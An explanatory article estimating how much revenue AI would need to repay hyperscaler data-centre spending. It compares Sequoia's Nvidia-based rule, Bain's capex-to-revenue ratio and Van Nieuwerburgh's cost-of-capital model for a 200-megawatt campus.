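# Can AI earn the trillions a year needed to repay its data centres?

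## What is being spent, and who has to earn it back

AI companies run their products in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with heavy-duty power supplies and cooling. Developers use them to train models on large amounts of text and other data, and then to run the finished model each time a customer asks it a question. The specialised chips that do this work are expensive, and whoever builds a data centre pays for them before any customer pays. Several analysts have estimated how much the industry would have to sell to make that money back, and their figures range from about $1.5 trillion to $6 trillion a year.

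Five American companies, which analysts call hyperscalers, do most of the spending: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last more than a year, which here means data centres, power equipment and chips. Together the five spent about $97 billion in 2020. By 2025 their yearly total had passed $400 billion, and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, gives a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026. AI sales are in the low hundreds of billions a year. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, estimates sales to business customers alone at $100 billion to $135 billion a year, based on sellers' disclosed recent sales scaled to a full year.

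The yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* show that most of the growth in capex is recent. Vanguard, an asset manager, does not name the companies, but its 2020 and 2025 figures match Van Nieuwerburgh's totals for the five.

| Year | Capex | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
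| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion | about +42% |

In 2020 the five companies accounted for 13% of all capex by S&P 500 companies, according to S&P Global (2026). By 2025 they accounted for 30%, and analysts expect 52% by 2028.

Forecasts for 2026 differ by tens of billions of dollars, depending on which companies they include and how capex is defined. *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026) reports that the consultancy Bain expects $780 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what the companies told investors at the end of October and gets $720 billion to $740 billion, excluding Oracle. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its figures don't match the calendar year. It spent about $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 and expects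 to spend up to $95 billion in the next, of which customers will repay up to $25 billion, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026). Adding either Oracle figure to Fitzgerald's range gives a total between $775 billion and $835 billion. The companies also define capex differently. Only some include finance leases, which are long rental contracts that work much like a purchase on credit. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* counts new finance leases for all five and gets nearly half a trillion dollars for 2025, well above Vanguard's $416 billion.

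Ordinary rental contracts hide more of the spending. Meta, for example, has committed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings once they open in 2028 and 2029, as Fitzgerald notes. Outside investors own the rest and, like Meta's shareholders, need to be repaid. Their money will come from Meta's rent.

### How much of the spending is for AI

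Hyperscalers had large businesses before the AI boom, and part of their capex still goes to those, such as Amazon's warehouses. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), notes that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment on Amazon's books at the end of 2025. That share covers everything Amazon has accumulated, but much more of its new spending goes to computing. Fitzgerald's figures for the third quarter of 2026 put $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in its cloud business, which rents out computing power over the internet. Many cloud customers, though, host websites and databases rather than run AI.

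A common rule of thumb is that three-quarters of hyperscaler capex is for AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) assigned $450 billion of a then-expected $600 billion to AI. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* projected a similar split worldwide, with AI accounting for $5.2 trillion, or 78%, of the $6.7 trillion to be invested in data centres by 2030. If three-quarters still holds, AI accounts for something like $600 billion of the 2026 total. The figure may well be higher, since companies have raised their plans mainly to add AI capacity.

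Even the AI portion of the spending does not all have to be recovered through AI sales. Alphabet's chief financial officer said in March 2026 that about half of the company's machine-learning computing, or just over half, would go to its cloud business that year. The rest serves other parts of the company, including search and advertising. Meta's data centres mostly support its own apps. If a better model helps Meta choose which advertisement to show, Meta can recover the cost of the chips through higher advertising revenue without selling any AI. Outsiders cannot separate these revenue streams with much confidence, because the companies do not publish a split.

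Treating the five hyperscalers' capex as the whole bill also leaves out spending by other owners of AI computing power. By Epoch AI's count, the five owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

### One customer's dollar

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the chain of companies through which money reaches the owners of data centres. A customer may subscribe to an application, paying per user per month. If the application's maker has no model of its own, it buys answers from a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, usually at a price per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer rents computing from a cloud company, often by the hour for each chip. The cloud company has bought its chips and servers from hardware makers such as Nvidia.

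Suppose the customer pays one dollar, and each company passes on part of what it receives. The amounts below are invented to keep the sums easy.

| Company | Receives | Pays the next company | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application maker | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Model developer | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Cloud company | $0.30 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Chip maker | $0.15 | nothing | $0.15 |
| Total | $1.95 | | $1.00 |

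Each company reports its own sales accurately, but adding the four revenues together makes it seem that AI earned $1.95, when only $1.00 came in from outside. If one company owned all four businesses, total revenue would fall to $1.00 even though the customer paid the same. The right-hand column can be added without double counting because it shows value added, which is each company's revenue minus what it buys from others. GDP is also a sum of value added. The useful measure for repaying data centres is end-customer revenue, which counts what final users pay only once.

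A cloud company buys chips with its own or borrowed money before its customers pay, so the chip maker's sales are the cloud company's capex. Counting Nvidia's revenue as money AI has earned therefore treats spending as income. Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, written by a venture investor, traces where money enters the system. It comes from customers who pay for AI and from investors who hope that customers will. If Nvidia invests in a small cloud company that spends the investment on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's revenue rises without any new customer paying for AI. As Catalyst says, this is not fraud, though it can mislead anyone who takes the extra revenue as a sign of demand.

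Estimates of AI spending depend heavily on how it is counted. In Dubach's comparison of published totals, worldwide business spending on AI comes to between $63 billion and $73 billion when each dollar is counted once and only audit-quality figures are included. The research firm Gartner's headline figure for the AI market is $1.478 trillion. Double counting explains part of the gap, but Gartner's figure also includes servers, chips and devices.

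The chain can also lead to mistakes about how much revenue is needed. In the example, customers must spend a dollar for every 30 cents the cloud company needs, because the application maker and the model developer have their own staff and costs to pay. An estimate of what cloud companies must collect is therefore much smaller than an estimate of what customers must spend for the same data centre. The cloud company is also the one that borrowed the money and built the data centre. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that the leading AI developers in effect get their data centres through the hyperscalers' balance sheets and credit ratings. If the developers have too few customers, much of the loss falls on the hyperscalers or their lenders.

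### What one machine must earn

A print shop can illustrate the accounting on a smaller scale than a data centre. Suppose it buys one machine for $100,000. Its revenue, the money customers pay for printing, is $50,000 a year. Paper, ink, electricity and the operator's wages cost $20,000 a year, which leaves $30,000 in cash. The operating cash-flow margin, the share of revenue left after running costs and before paying for the machine, is therefore 60%. The machine's useful life, the time the owner expects it to earn enough to be worth running, is five years.

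Accountants spread the $100,000 over the useful life, at $20,000 a year, instead of charging it all to the first year. This yearly charge is called depreciation. Profit is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, which comes to $10,000 a year here. So the shop reports a profit in its first year even though its bank balance has fallen by $70,000. Hyperscalers are in a similar position. Epoch AI found that all five were still profitable in 2026 even as their capex was catching up with the cash from their operations.

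Reported profit depends on the owner's estimate of a machine's useful life. If the owner assumed ten years instead of five, depreciation would halve and reported profit would double to $20,000, with the same machine doing the same work. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to 40. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for the shorter-lived computing equipment, and warned in the March draft of the paper that such hardware goes out of date faster than the aircraft that lenders are used to financing.

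Getting the $100,000 back, and nothing more, takes $20,000 of cash a year for five years. At a 60% margin that means sales of about $33,300 a year. But investors could have put their money elsewhere, so they ask for a yearly percentage on it, the required return. Say it is 10%. The shop then owes 10% a year on whatever part of the $100,000 it has not yet paid back, and the level payment that clears the debt in five years is about $26,400. Sales have to reach $44,000 a year. In general, for a machine that costs C, with a required return r, a useful life of n years and a margin m:

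yearly revenue = C × r ÷ (m × (1 − (1 + r)^−n))

The result is sensitive to each of these inputs. If the machine lasts three years instead of five, the shop needs about $67,000 a year, or 50% more. If the margin is 40% instead of 60%, the shop needs about $66,000.

### A sum for the life of the equipment, or a sum for each year

Five years of sales at $44,000 a year come to $220,000, which is the machine's lifetime revenue requirement. The lifetime revenue requirement is the total sales that one year's capex must bring in over the life of the equipment. The annual revenue requirement is the sales needed each year once the equipment is in full use, or $44,000 for this machine.

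If the shop buys an identical machine every year, it will have five running from the fifth year on. Each has to bring in $44,000 a year, so together they have to bring in $220,000 a year, the same amount one machine has to bring in over its lifetime. The two amounts always match when capex is the same every year, because the number of machines in use equals the number of years each one lasts.

When capex is growing, the revenue needed in a given year is less than the revenue that year's capex must earn over its lifetime, and hyperscaler capex has been growing very fast. Suppose, for simplicity, that all equipment lasts five years and starts earning in the year of purchase. The equipment in use in 2026 is then whatever the companies bought from 2022 to 2026. On Vanguard's numbers, those purchases average $349 billion a year, or 45% of the $777 billion forecast for 2026. The revenue needed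 in 2026 would therefore be 45% of what that year's capex must earn over its lifetime, whatever margin and required return one assumes. Analysts expect capex to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If it does, the proportion rises to about 90% by 2030.

This matters whenever someone compares a required sum with current sales. Comparing a lifetime figure for 2026's capex with one year's sales makes that year's requirement look more than twice as large as it is. The annual figure for 2026 makes the requirement look too small, because it leaves out a large increase that is already on order. Bain's $6 trillion is an annual figure for 2031.

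### What would count as justified

Whether AI spending is "justified" depends on the test. The easiest test for investors is whether they get their money back, which takes sales of $33,300 a year at the print shop. But someone who waits five years just to recover the same $100,000 has done worse than a buyer of government bonds, so investors normally want repayment at their required return, which takes sales of $44,000 a year. The estimates in trillions are based on this kind of test. They use required revenue, which is the sales that would give investors a stated return, not a forecast of actual sales.

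Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argue in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that the boom will last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations. If firms fall short of those expectations, data-centre construction could stop even if nobody lost money outright.

Society can gain even when investors lose money. Suppose the shop goes bankrupt after two years and its creditors sell the machine for $30,000. The new owner can print cheaply, and customers in the town are better off. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* lists the American canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom among the cases where a transformative technology came with too much investment and then a market correction. This third test counts the value to users,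 and sellers keep only part of that value as revenue (their capture rate). Conversely, if an AI search service takes a billion dollars of advertising from a rival, its investors may do very well out of money that advertisers were already spending, and the public may be no better off.

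## Estimates from simple ratios

The quickest way to estimate required revenue is to multiply one spending figure. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, multiplies the chip maker Nvidia's sales by four. The consultancy Bain multiplies projected capital spending by four. Cahn's latest answer is $1.5 trillion for several years of sales, whereas Bain's is $6 trillion for one year.

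### Four times Nvidia's sales

Nvidia is the leading maker of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. In September 2023 Cahn, in *AI's $200B Question*, worked out how much final users would have to spend for Nvidia's customers to get their money back:

1. Take Nvidia's run-rate revenue from data centres, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. Cahn used $50 billion, which analysts thought Nvidia would reach by the end of 2023.
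2. Double it, because each dollar spent on a GPU needs roughly another dollar to run it in a data centre. That makes $100 billion.
3. Double it again, because the company using the GPU, which could be a startup or a coffee chain, needs a 50% margin and so has to sell $2 of products for every $1 of computing. That makes $200 billion.

Cahn repeated the calculation in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024) and *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (June 2025), and in *AI's $1.5T Question* (July 2026). He stated the Nvidia figures for 2023 and 2025; the 2024 and 2026 figures are his answers divided by four.

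| Date | Nvidia's run-rate data-centre revenue | Doubled for the rest of the data centre | Doubled for a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The last column adds up to about $3.1 trillion. Cahn rounds this to $3 trillion and calls it the revenue that the whole build-out since ChatGPT's launch must eventually bring in. He concedes that a careful total would use Nvidia's sales over each preceding twelve-month period instead of run rates. Run rates are higher when sales are rising, which probably makes $3 trillion a little too high.

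### Lifetime figures that reporters take for yearly ones

Each of Cahn's four answers is a lifetime revenue requirement, as he said in 2023 and 2026. His 2024 article doesn't use the word "lifetime", and readers often took its figure as yearly, as Tom's Hardware did in the title *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*. Tim Fernholz made a different mistake in StrictlyVC's newsletter *OpenAI loses top exec Fidji Simo*, which gave Cahn's figure for AI infrastructure spending in 2026 as $1.5 trillion, twice his actual figure.

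Cahn's own comparisons make it easy to read his figures as yearly. In 2023 he guessed generously at what big companies might earn from AI in a year, with $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple and $5 billion each for six others. He subtracted the total from $200 billion and found a hole of more than $125 billion, which had grown to $500 billion by June 2024. But this subtracts one year's sales from a lifetime sum, which works only if capex stays level. Cahn did attach the condition that capex stay at "today's levels", but it rose, and Nvidia's run-rate increased more than sevenfold between his first estimate and his fourth.

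If equipment lasts five years and its sales arrive evenly, each year's purchases must bring in a fifth of their required lifetime sales annually. The purchases in the table's four rows then require about $630 billion of sales in 2026. That is 42% of the headline $1.5 trillion, close to the 45% that Vanguard's capex figures gave for the same year, but still several times current AI sales.

### How well the two doublings hold up

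Some readers of the first article disputed that non-GPU costs were half of the total. Cahn replied in a 2024 footnote that Nvidia had given the same split in a presentation to analysts in October 2023, a few days after his article. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a training campus provides a check from outside the chip business. It puts computing equipment at two-thirds of the cost, so doubling Nvidia's sales gives the right total if Nvidia gets about three-quarters of the equipment money.

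However, the doubling has covered different costs in different years. The second dollar was for energy in 2023, for energy, buildings and backup generators in 2024, and for the other parts of data-centre capex in 2026. Electricity bills are a running cost, not capex, so in the 2026 version they have to come out of the margin.

The margin also has more to cover than it did in 2023. Cahn said then that his sum included no margin for the cloud companies, so the true requirement was higher. It would have been $400 billion if they had also needed 50%. In 2026 he uses a single 50% margin for the hyperscaler and the AI product company together. Half of sales pays for the data centre, and the other half has to cover electricity, staff, marketing and any profit at both companies. If running costs use up that half, investors only get their money back. For them to earn 10% a year on equipment that lasts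 five years, as in the print-shop example, running costs can take no more than about a third of sales. Cahn's $1.5 trillion is on the low side by that standard. The next section covers estimates that start from a required return.

He expects it to fall further behind, for two reasons. Nvidia's sales leave out chips that other companies design, such as Google's own AI chips, and these are a growing part of the market. Memory has also become much more expensive, as have other scarce materials, so each dollar of chips now brings more than a dollar of other costs. Cahn says that the revenue needed per gigawatt of data-centre capacity has risen sharply. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, and the industry measures data centres by the power they can draw.)

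He checked the 2026 figure by doubling expected hyperscaler data-centre capex, about $750 billion, to allow for the margin, which again gave $1.5 trillion. The match is only partly reassuring, because the two estimates cover different spending and the differences happen to cancel out. Nvidia sells to many buyers besides the hyperscalers, while the hyperscalers also buy chips from other suppliers and build some capacity unrelated to AI. If the five hyperscalers spend about $600 billion on AI in 2026, as the three-quarters rule of thumb suggests, doubling that gives $1.2 trillion, before counting other owners of AI computing.

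The best-known objection to Cahn's 2023 article, which did not dispute its arithmetic, was that buying GPUs is like building railways, where the trains and destinations come later. In 2024 Cahn said he mostly agreed, but argued that the comparison makes GPUs look like a better investment than they are. The owner of the only track between two cities can charge what it likes, but many companies rent out GPUs by the hour, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them. Track also stays useful, while chips lose value as better ones come out. Nvidia's next chip at the time offered 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, or twice as much computing per dollar. To compete, companies renting out the older chip would eventually have to cut their prices by about half. Besides, railway investors lost a great deal of money.

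The multiplier in his rule is four whether the chips last three years or six, and whether rental prices hold steady or halve. If prices fall, the required sum does not change but becomes harder to earn.

### Capex at a quarter of revenue

Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (September 2025) projects the computing power that AI will need by 2030 and puts the cost of building it at $500 billion a year. It then applies what Bain calls sustainable ratios of capex to revenue at cloud companies, and estimates that this spending would require $2 trillion of annual revenue. The implied ratio is 25%.

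Bain also estimated how much of the $2 trillion a year companies could cover if they moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and put their savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research into new data centres. The total fell $800 billion a year short. Much of the $1.2 trillion it did find would be money that companies already spend on computers, though Bain's press release, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025), describes the full $2 trillion as new revenue.

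A year later Bain raised its estimate to $6 trillion in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026). Dina reports that Bain based the estimate on annual AI infrastructure spending, which could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, and again assumed that capex is about 25% of revenue.

| Bain's report | Projected capex | Ratio to revenue | Required revenue | Target year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
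| September 2025 | $500 billion a year | 25% | $2 trillion a year | 2030 |
| September 2026 | $1.5 trillion a year | 25% | $6 trillion a year | 2031 |

The ratio is the same in both years, so the requirement tripled only because Bain's capex projection did. A $1 trillion increase in projected capex over twelve months raised the requirement by $4 trillion.

The two projections probably differ partly because they cover different things. The 2026 projection includes upgrades to existing chips, memory and networking as well as new data centres. The 2025 projection is vague about geography. The article's summary ties $500 billion a year to 100 gigawatts of new demand in the United States, while the press release refers to 200 gigawatts worldwide.

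Judging by the cost per gigawatt, the 2025 figure seems low on either reading. Five years at $500 billion a year is $2.5 trillion, or $25 billion per gigawatt using the American capacity total and $12.5 billion using the worldwide one. Van Nieuwerburgh's training campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt. In Bain's newer model, according to Dina, nearly 150 gigawatts by 2030 would cost $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion, or $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt.

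Other forecasters project capex of a similar size. Goldman Sachs expects AI capex to rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, according to Augment's *$725B in Capex*. S&P Global (2026) expects the AI infrastructure market to grow from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. If this spending were 25% of revenue, it would require revenue of $6.4 trillion in 2031 and $4.8 trillion in 2030. The forecasters' agreement is weak evidence that the spending will happen, because they can all see the same company plans and chip orders.

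The $6 trillion is a year's sales, and it corresponds to spending in 2031, which would be nearly double the $780 billion Bain expects from the hyperscalers in 2026. News reports tend to tie it to what companies are building now. Business Standard's *Bain* (2026) describes it as justifying "the capital being deployed", and Dina describes it as paying for the data centres "being built today". The phrase "$6 Trillion Buildout" in Quinn's title makes it sound like a construction bill. The estimated construction bill to 2030 is a separate figure that happens to be about the same size.

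Talking Points Memo's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue's Gonna Come From*, published two days after Bain's report, points out that the required revenue nearly equals the $6.4 trillion that the research firm Gartner expects the world to spend on all information technology in 2026. It also objects that about half the total depends on products nobody has thought of yet, though it grants that nobody in 1995 could have listed what the internet would make possible. This objection is a good reason to doubt that the revenue will arrive, but not to doubt the estimate of how much is required, which doesn't depend on where the money would come from.

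### The same capex under both rules

Suppose the industry's capex is $1.5 trillion in a year. The short version of Cahn's rule, which starts from capex, doubles this to get $3 trillion in required revenue. Bain's rule quadruples it to get $6 trillion.

| | Cahn's rule | Bain's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capex in the year | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Capex as a share of required revenue | 50% | 25% |
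| Result | $3 trillion | $6 trillion |
| When customers pay it | over the life of the equipment | in one year |
| Yearly requirement if capex stays at $1.5 trillion | $3 trillion | $6 trillion |

Cahn's $3 trillion is a lifetime total, while Bain's figure is annual. But if the industry spends $1.5 trillion every year, Cahn's $3 trillion is also the yearly requirement, and Bain's figure is still twice as large.

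The remaining disagreement is about how much money the rest of the business needs. For every dollar of capex, Cahn's rule leaves one dollar for electricity, staff, sales, research and profit combined, while Bain's leaves three. Cloud companies have large costs besides equipment, so Bain's figure is more realistic if AI companies turn out to have similar costs and profits. If AI companies need few staff per dollar of sales, Cahn's may be closer.

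Another problem with Bain's allowance is that its ratio describes what cloud companies spend and collect, while the revenue it looks for comes from final customers, through subscriptions, advertising and business software. In the invented example of a customer's dollar, the cloud company received only 30 cents. On that split, customers would have to spend $20 trillion for cloud companies to collect $6 trillion. Bain evidently means the $6 trillion to be end-customer revenue, which assumes that the whole chain of companies together would spend the same share of its sales on capex as a cloud company does alone.

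### A mature ratio in a growing industry

Capex is now far more than a quarter of AI revenue. At Bain's ratio, the $780 billion of capex expected for 2026 would require $3.1 trillion in sales this year, and actual AI sales are a small fraction of that. Bain applies the ratio to 2031, not 2026, so its estimate depends on whether the industry looks mature by then.

Growth alone changes the ratio, even if the business is exactly as profitable. Suppose an industry needs $1.25 of equipment for every dollar of yearly sales, and the equipment lasts five years. With no growth it replaces a fifth of the equipment each year, which costs 25 cents per dollar of sales. This is Bain's ratio. A growing industry must also buy equipment for its new customers. When sales and capex both grow at a yearly rate g, capex as a share of sales is

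1.25 ÷ (1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)² + 1/(1 + g)³ + 1/(1 + g)⁴)

| Yearly growth | Capex as a share of sales | Sales that go with $1.5 trillion of capex |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | $6.0 trillion |
| 15% | 32% | $4.6 trillion |
| 30% | 39% | $3.8 trillion |
| 72% | 56% | $2.7 trillion |

The bottom row uses the recent growth rate of hyperscaler capex, which Epoch AI puts at 72% a year. The 15% row is closer to forecasts up to 2031, since Bain's figures imply growth of about 14% a year from 2026 and Goldman Sachs's about 16%. On these assumptions, Bain's $6 trillion is more than $1 trillion too high.

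The estimate could also be too low, because the cloud companies behind the ratio were presumably growing themselves. If they spent 25% of revenue on capex while growing 30% a year, the same kind of business growing at 15% would spend only about 21%, and $1.5 trillion of capex would then imply $7.3 trillion of sales. Bain's 2025 article calls the ratios "sustainable" without giving the growth rates behind them, so it is hard to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low, but adjusting for growth can move it by more than a trillion dollars either way.

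A different ratio can make the spending look cheap by counting the same profit more than once. One reader commented under Epoch AI's article that the three largest cloud companies could have combined revenue of $585 billion by the end of 2027. At a 35% operating margin they would make about $205 billion a year, and the commenter allowed three years for payback, which seemed to justify about $615 billion of capex every year. But three years of that profit would repay only one year of capex, and the companies would have spent about $1.8 trillion by then. Operating profit is calculated after depreciation, so they would have more cash than this, but sales would still need to keep growing quickly after 2027 to repay the spending.

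### Whether the capex would happen without the revenue

A deeper objection applies to any revenue requirement based on future capex, because companies decide how much to build partly by looking at what they sell. If AI revenue were heading for $2 trillion in 2031, few boards would approve $1.5 trillion of new data centres that year. Capex would fall, and so would the revenue requirement. Bain's reasoning is therefore circular, since it calculates the revenue needed to justify spending that would make sense only if that revenue came.

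The same ratio can be used to estimate how much capex a given revenue would support. Dina reports that, by Bain's estimate, existing kinds of AI product could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031, a figure that a later section examines. If capex were 25% of revenue, that would support $300 billion to $450 billion of capex a year, which is less than the hyperscalers already spend. On this reading, Bain's estimate implies that capex will fall sharply unless new kinds of product appear.

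Bain treats the build-out as uncertain. In 2025 it warned technology executives that they could be left with "catastrophic unutilized power and compute capacity" if they built for continued growth and the trend slowed, and that they would lose market share if they held back and the growth lasted. David Crawford, who chairs its global technology practice, says the industry is building well ahead of demand. Bain's $6 trillion is therefore best read as the amount the industry would need if the build-out goes ahead as projected, which it may not.

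In practice, companies build ahead of sales because they expect something large. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that total data-centre spending implied a certain probability of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. He thought this implied probability was rising just as prominent researchers were moving their own forecasts for such AI further into the future. By July 2026 his tone had changed. He attributed the year's jump in capex to AI agents that can work on long tasks, and said AI coding had given data centres a clearer way to earn money. Capex based on expectations can far exceed revenue for years, and it can also change quickly.

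Big projects can often be scaled down after they are announced. A comment under *Power Overwhelming*, an essay on AI revenue on the forum LessWrong, describes a five-year project announced at 15 gigawatts and $750 billion, which cloud companies are happy to sign because they expect to be able to shrink it after three years if it isn't working out. An estimate that treats every announcement as a commitment overstates what customers will have to pay for.

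Cahn's method accounts better than Bain's for equipment that companies have already bought. If capex fell to zero, Bain's ratio would put the required revenue at zero too, although existing data centres would still need paying for. Cahn counts chips that Nvidia has sold or is about to sell, so his $3 trillion would hardly change if building stopped.

The circularity therefore matters less with every year that spending continues. If capex were $780 billion in 2026, grew 15% a year and stopped after 2028, the industry would have spent about $2.7 trillion. Under Cahn's rule, that spending would have to bring in $5.4 trillion over the life of the equipment. In 2029 and 2030, the industry would still need sales of about $1.1 trillion a year to cover those purchases.

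## Estimates from the costs and returns of data centres

Cahn's and Bain's multipliers don't show how long the equipment is assumed to last or what return it has to earn, which are the first things an investor would ask. Another way to estimate required revenue is to start from the cost of building one data centre and calculate what its owner must collect each year. This takes more assumptions, but they are all explicit and anyone can change them.

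### The yearly payment that clears a cost

To someone who could earn 10% elsewhere, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth 1 ÷ 1.10, or about 91 cents today. A dollar that arrives in two years is worth 1 ÷ 1.10², or about 83 cents. An investment earns exactly its required return when all its future cash, marked down in this way, adds up to what it cost. If the cash is the same amount A every year for n years, then

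C = A ÷ (1 + r) + A ÷ (1 + r)² + … + A ÷ (1 + r)^n

where C is the cost and r the required return. Solving for A gives the capital-recovery formula:

yearly cash needed = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This is the print-shop formula without the margin, and banks use it to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage.

| Useful life | Cash needed each year per dollar of cost, at a 10% return |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 40 cents |
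| 5 years | 26 cents |
| 6 years | 23 cents |
| 10 years | 16 cents |
| 20 years | 12 cents |
| 30 years | 11 cents |

In the table, an extra year of life lowers the payment a lot for short-lived assets such as AI chips, but barely changes it for long-lived ones such as buildings, where nearly all of the payment is the investor's 10% return.

### One 200-megawatt campus

The most detailed published model of this kind comes from Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School. The training campus in his model costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building (at $11 million per megawatt), and $0.4 billion for substations, power lines and the grid connection.

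Van Nieuwerburgh calculated the $5.6 billion in two ways. In his March draft, he assumed that AI chips use 70% of the campus's 200 megawatts and cost $40 million per megawatt. In September, he counted racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power, and the rest can run about 1,170 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, which leaves about $0.9 billion for other equipment.

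EconoTimes gives the model's other main assumptions in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity*: a 10% return, a six-year life for the computing equipment and a 50% operating cash-flow margin. The return is "unlevered", which means that the calculation ignores borrowing and treats the owner as having paid for everything in cash. If the building and power equipment last 20 years, the sums are:

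| Part of the campus | Cost | Useful life | Cash needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5,600 million | 6 years | $1,286 million |
| Building and power | $2,600 million | 20 years | $305 million |
| Whole campus | $8,200 million | | $1,591 million |

At a 50% margin, the campus needs about $3.2 billion in sales a year. Assuming a life of 15 or 30 years for the building changes that by only about 2%.

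The campus would need most of this money even if investors earned no return. It would need $2.1 billion a year just to pay back their investment, and $3.4 billion to give them a 12% return. Two-thirds of the requirement is the cost of things that wear out or go out of date, mostly chips.

The 50% margin is harder to judge. A campus that draws 200 megawatts all year uses about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly $120 million at 7 cents each, or under 4% of sales. A company that only rents out chips might therefore keep well over half of its revenue as cash. A company that also develops models and sells applications must pay researchers and salespeople, and could easily keep less.

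### From one campus to $3.55 trillion

The October version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published as a working paper, puts new American capacity in operation by 2032 at 188 gigawatts, equal to 940 campuses of 200 megawatts. If each campus needed to earn $3.2 billion a year, the total would be about $3.0 trillion a year. The published figure is $3.55 trillion, 19% more.

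Rising construction costs probably explain the difference. The $8.2 billion is a 2025 price, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects the cost of a campus to rise about 4% a year, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, a Chinese news article about a podcast interview with him. Four and a half years of such increases add 19%, which would fit a build-out with its midpoint around 2029. The investment total also suggests rising costs, since 188 gigawatts would cost $7.7 trillion at 2025 prices and the October version gives nearly $9 trillion.

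The published sensitivities fit this explanation too. The same 19% uplift brings the simple calculation to within 1% of both of them.

| Assumptions | Simple calculation | With 19% added | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% margin, 6-year equipment | $2.99 trillion | $3.55 trillion | $3.55 trillion |
| 33% margin, 6-year equipment | $4.53 trillion | $5.38 trillion | $5.38 trillion |
| 50% margin, 3-year equipment | $4.81 trillion | $5.71 trillion | $5.7 trillion |

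Data centres that open in 2032 will take time to fill, so nobody has to collect the full $3.55 trillion in that year.

The September draft had a higher requirement, $3.725 trillion a year, for slightly less capacity (183 gigawatts). It also had more investment, $10.3 trillion against nearly $9 trillion in October. Much of the fall in investment comes from a change in what Van Nieuwerburgh counts. The September total included money spent by 2032 on projects that open later, as EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* notes, but the October total does not. Those projects amounted to another 118 gigawatts.

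That change can't explain the lower revenue figure if both versions count only capacity that is open by 2032. The revenue required per gigawatt fell from $20.4 billion a year to $18.9 billion, so Van Nieuwerburgh must also have changed something about costs or timing. The older numbers are still in circulation, and Brookings' podcast page, *The $10 trillion question* (2026), has the September investment total in its title.

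### How long a chip keeps earning

If chips last three years instead of six, the requirement rises by more than $2 trillion a year. The lives in between give:

| Useful life of computing equipment | Annual revenue requirement for 188 gigawatts |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $5.7 trillion |
| 4 years | $4.6 trillion |
| 5 years | $4.0 trillion |
| 6 years | $3.55 trillion |
| 8 years | $3.0 trillion |

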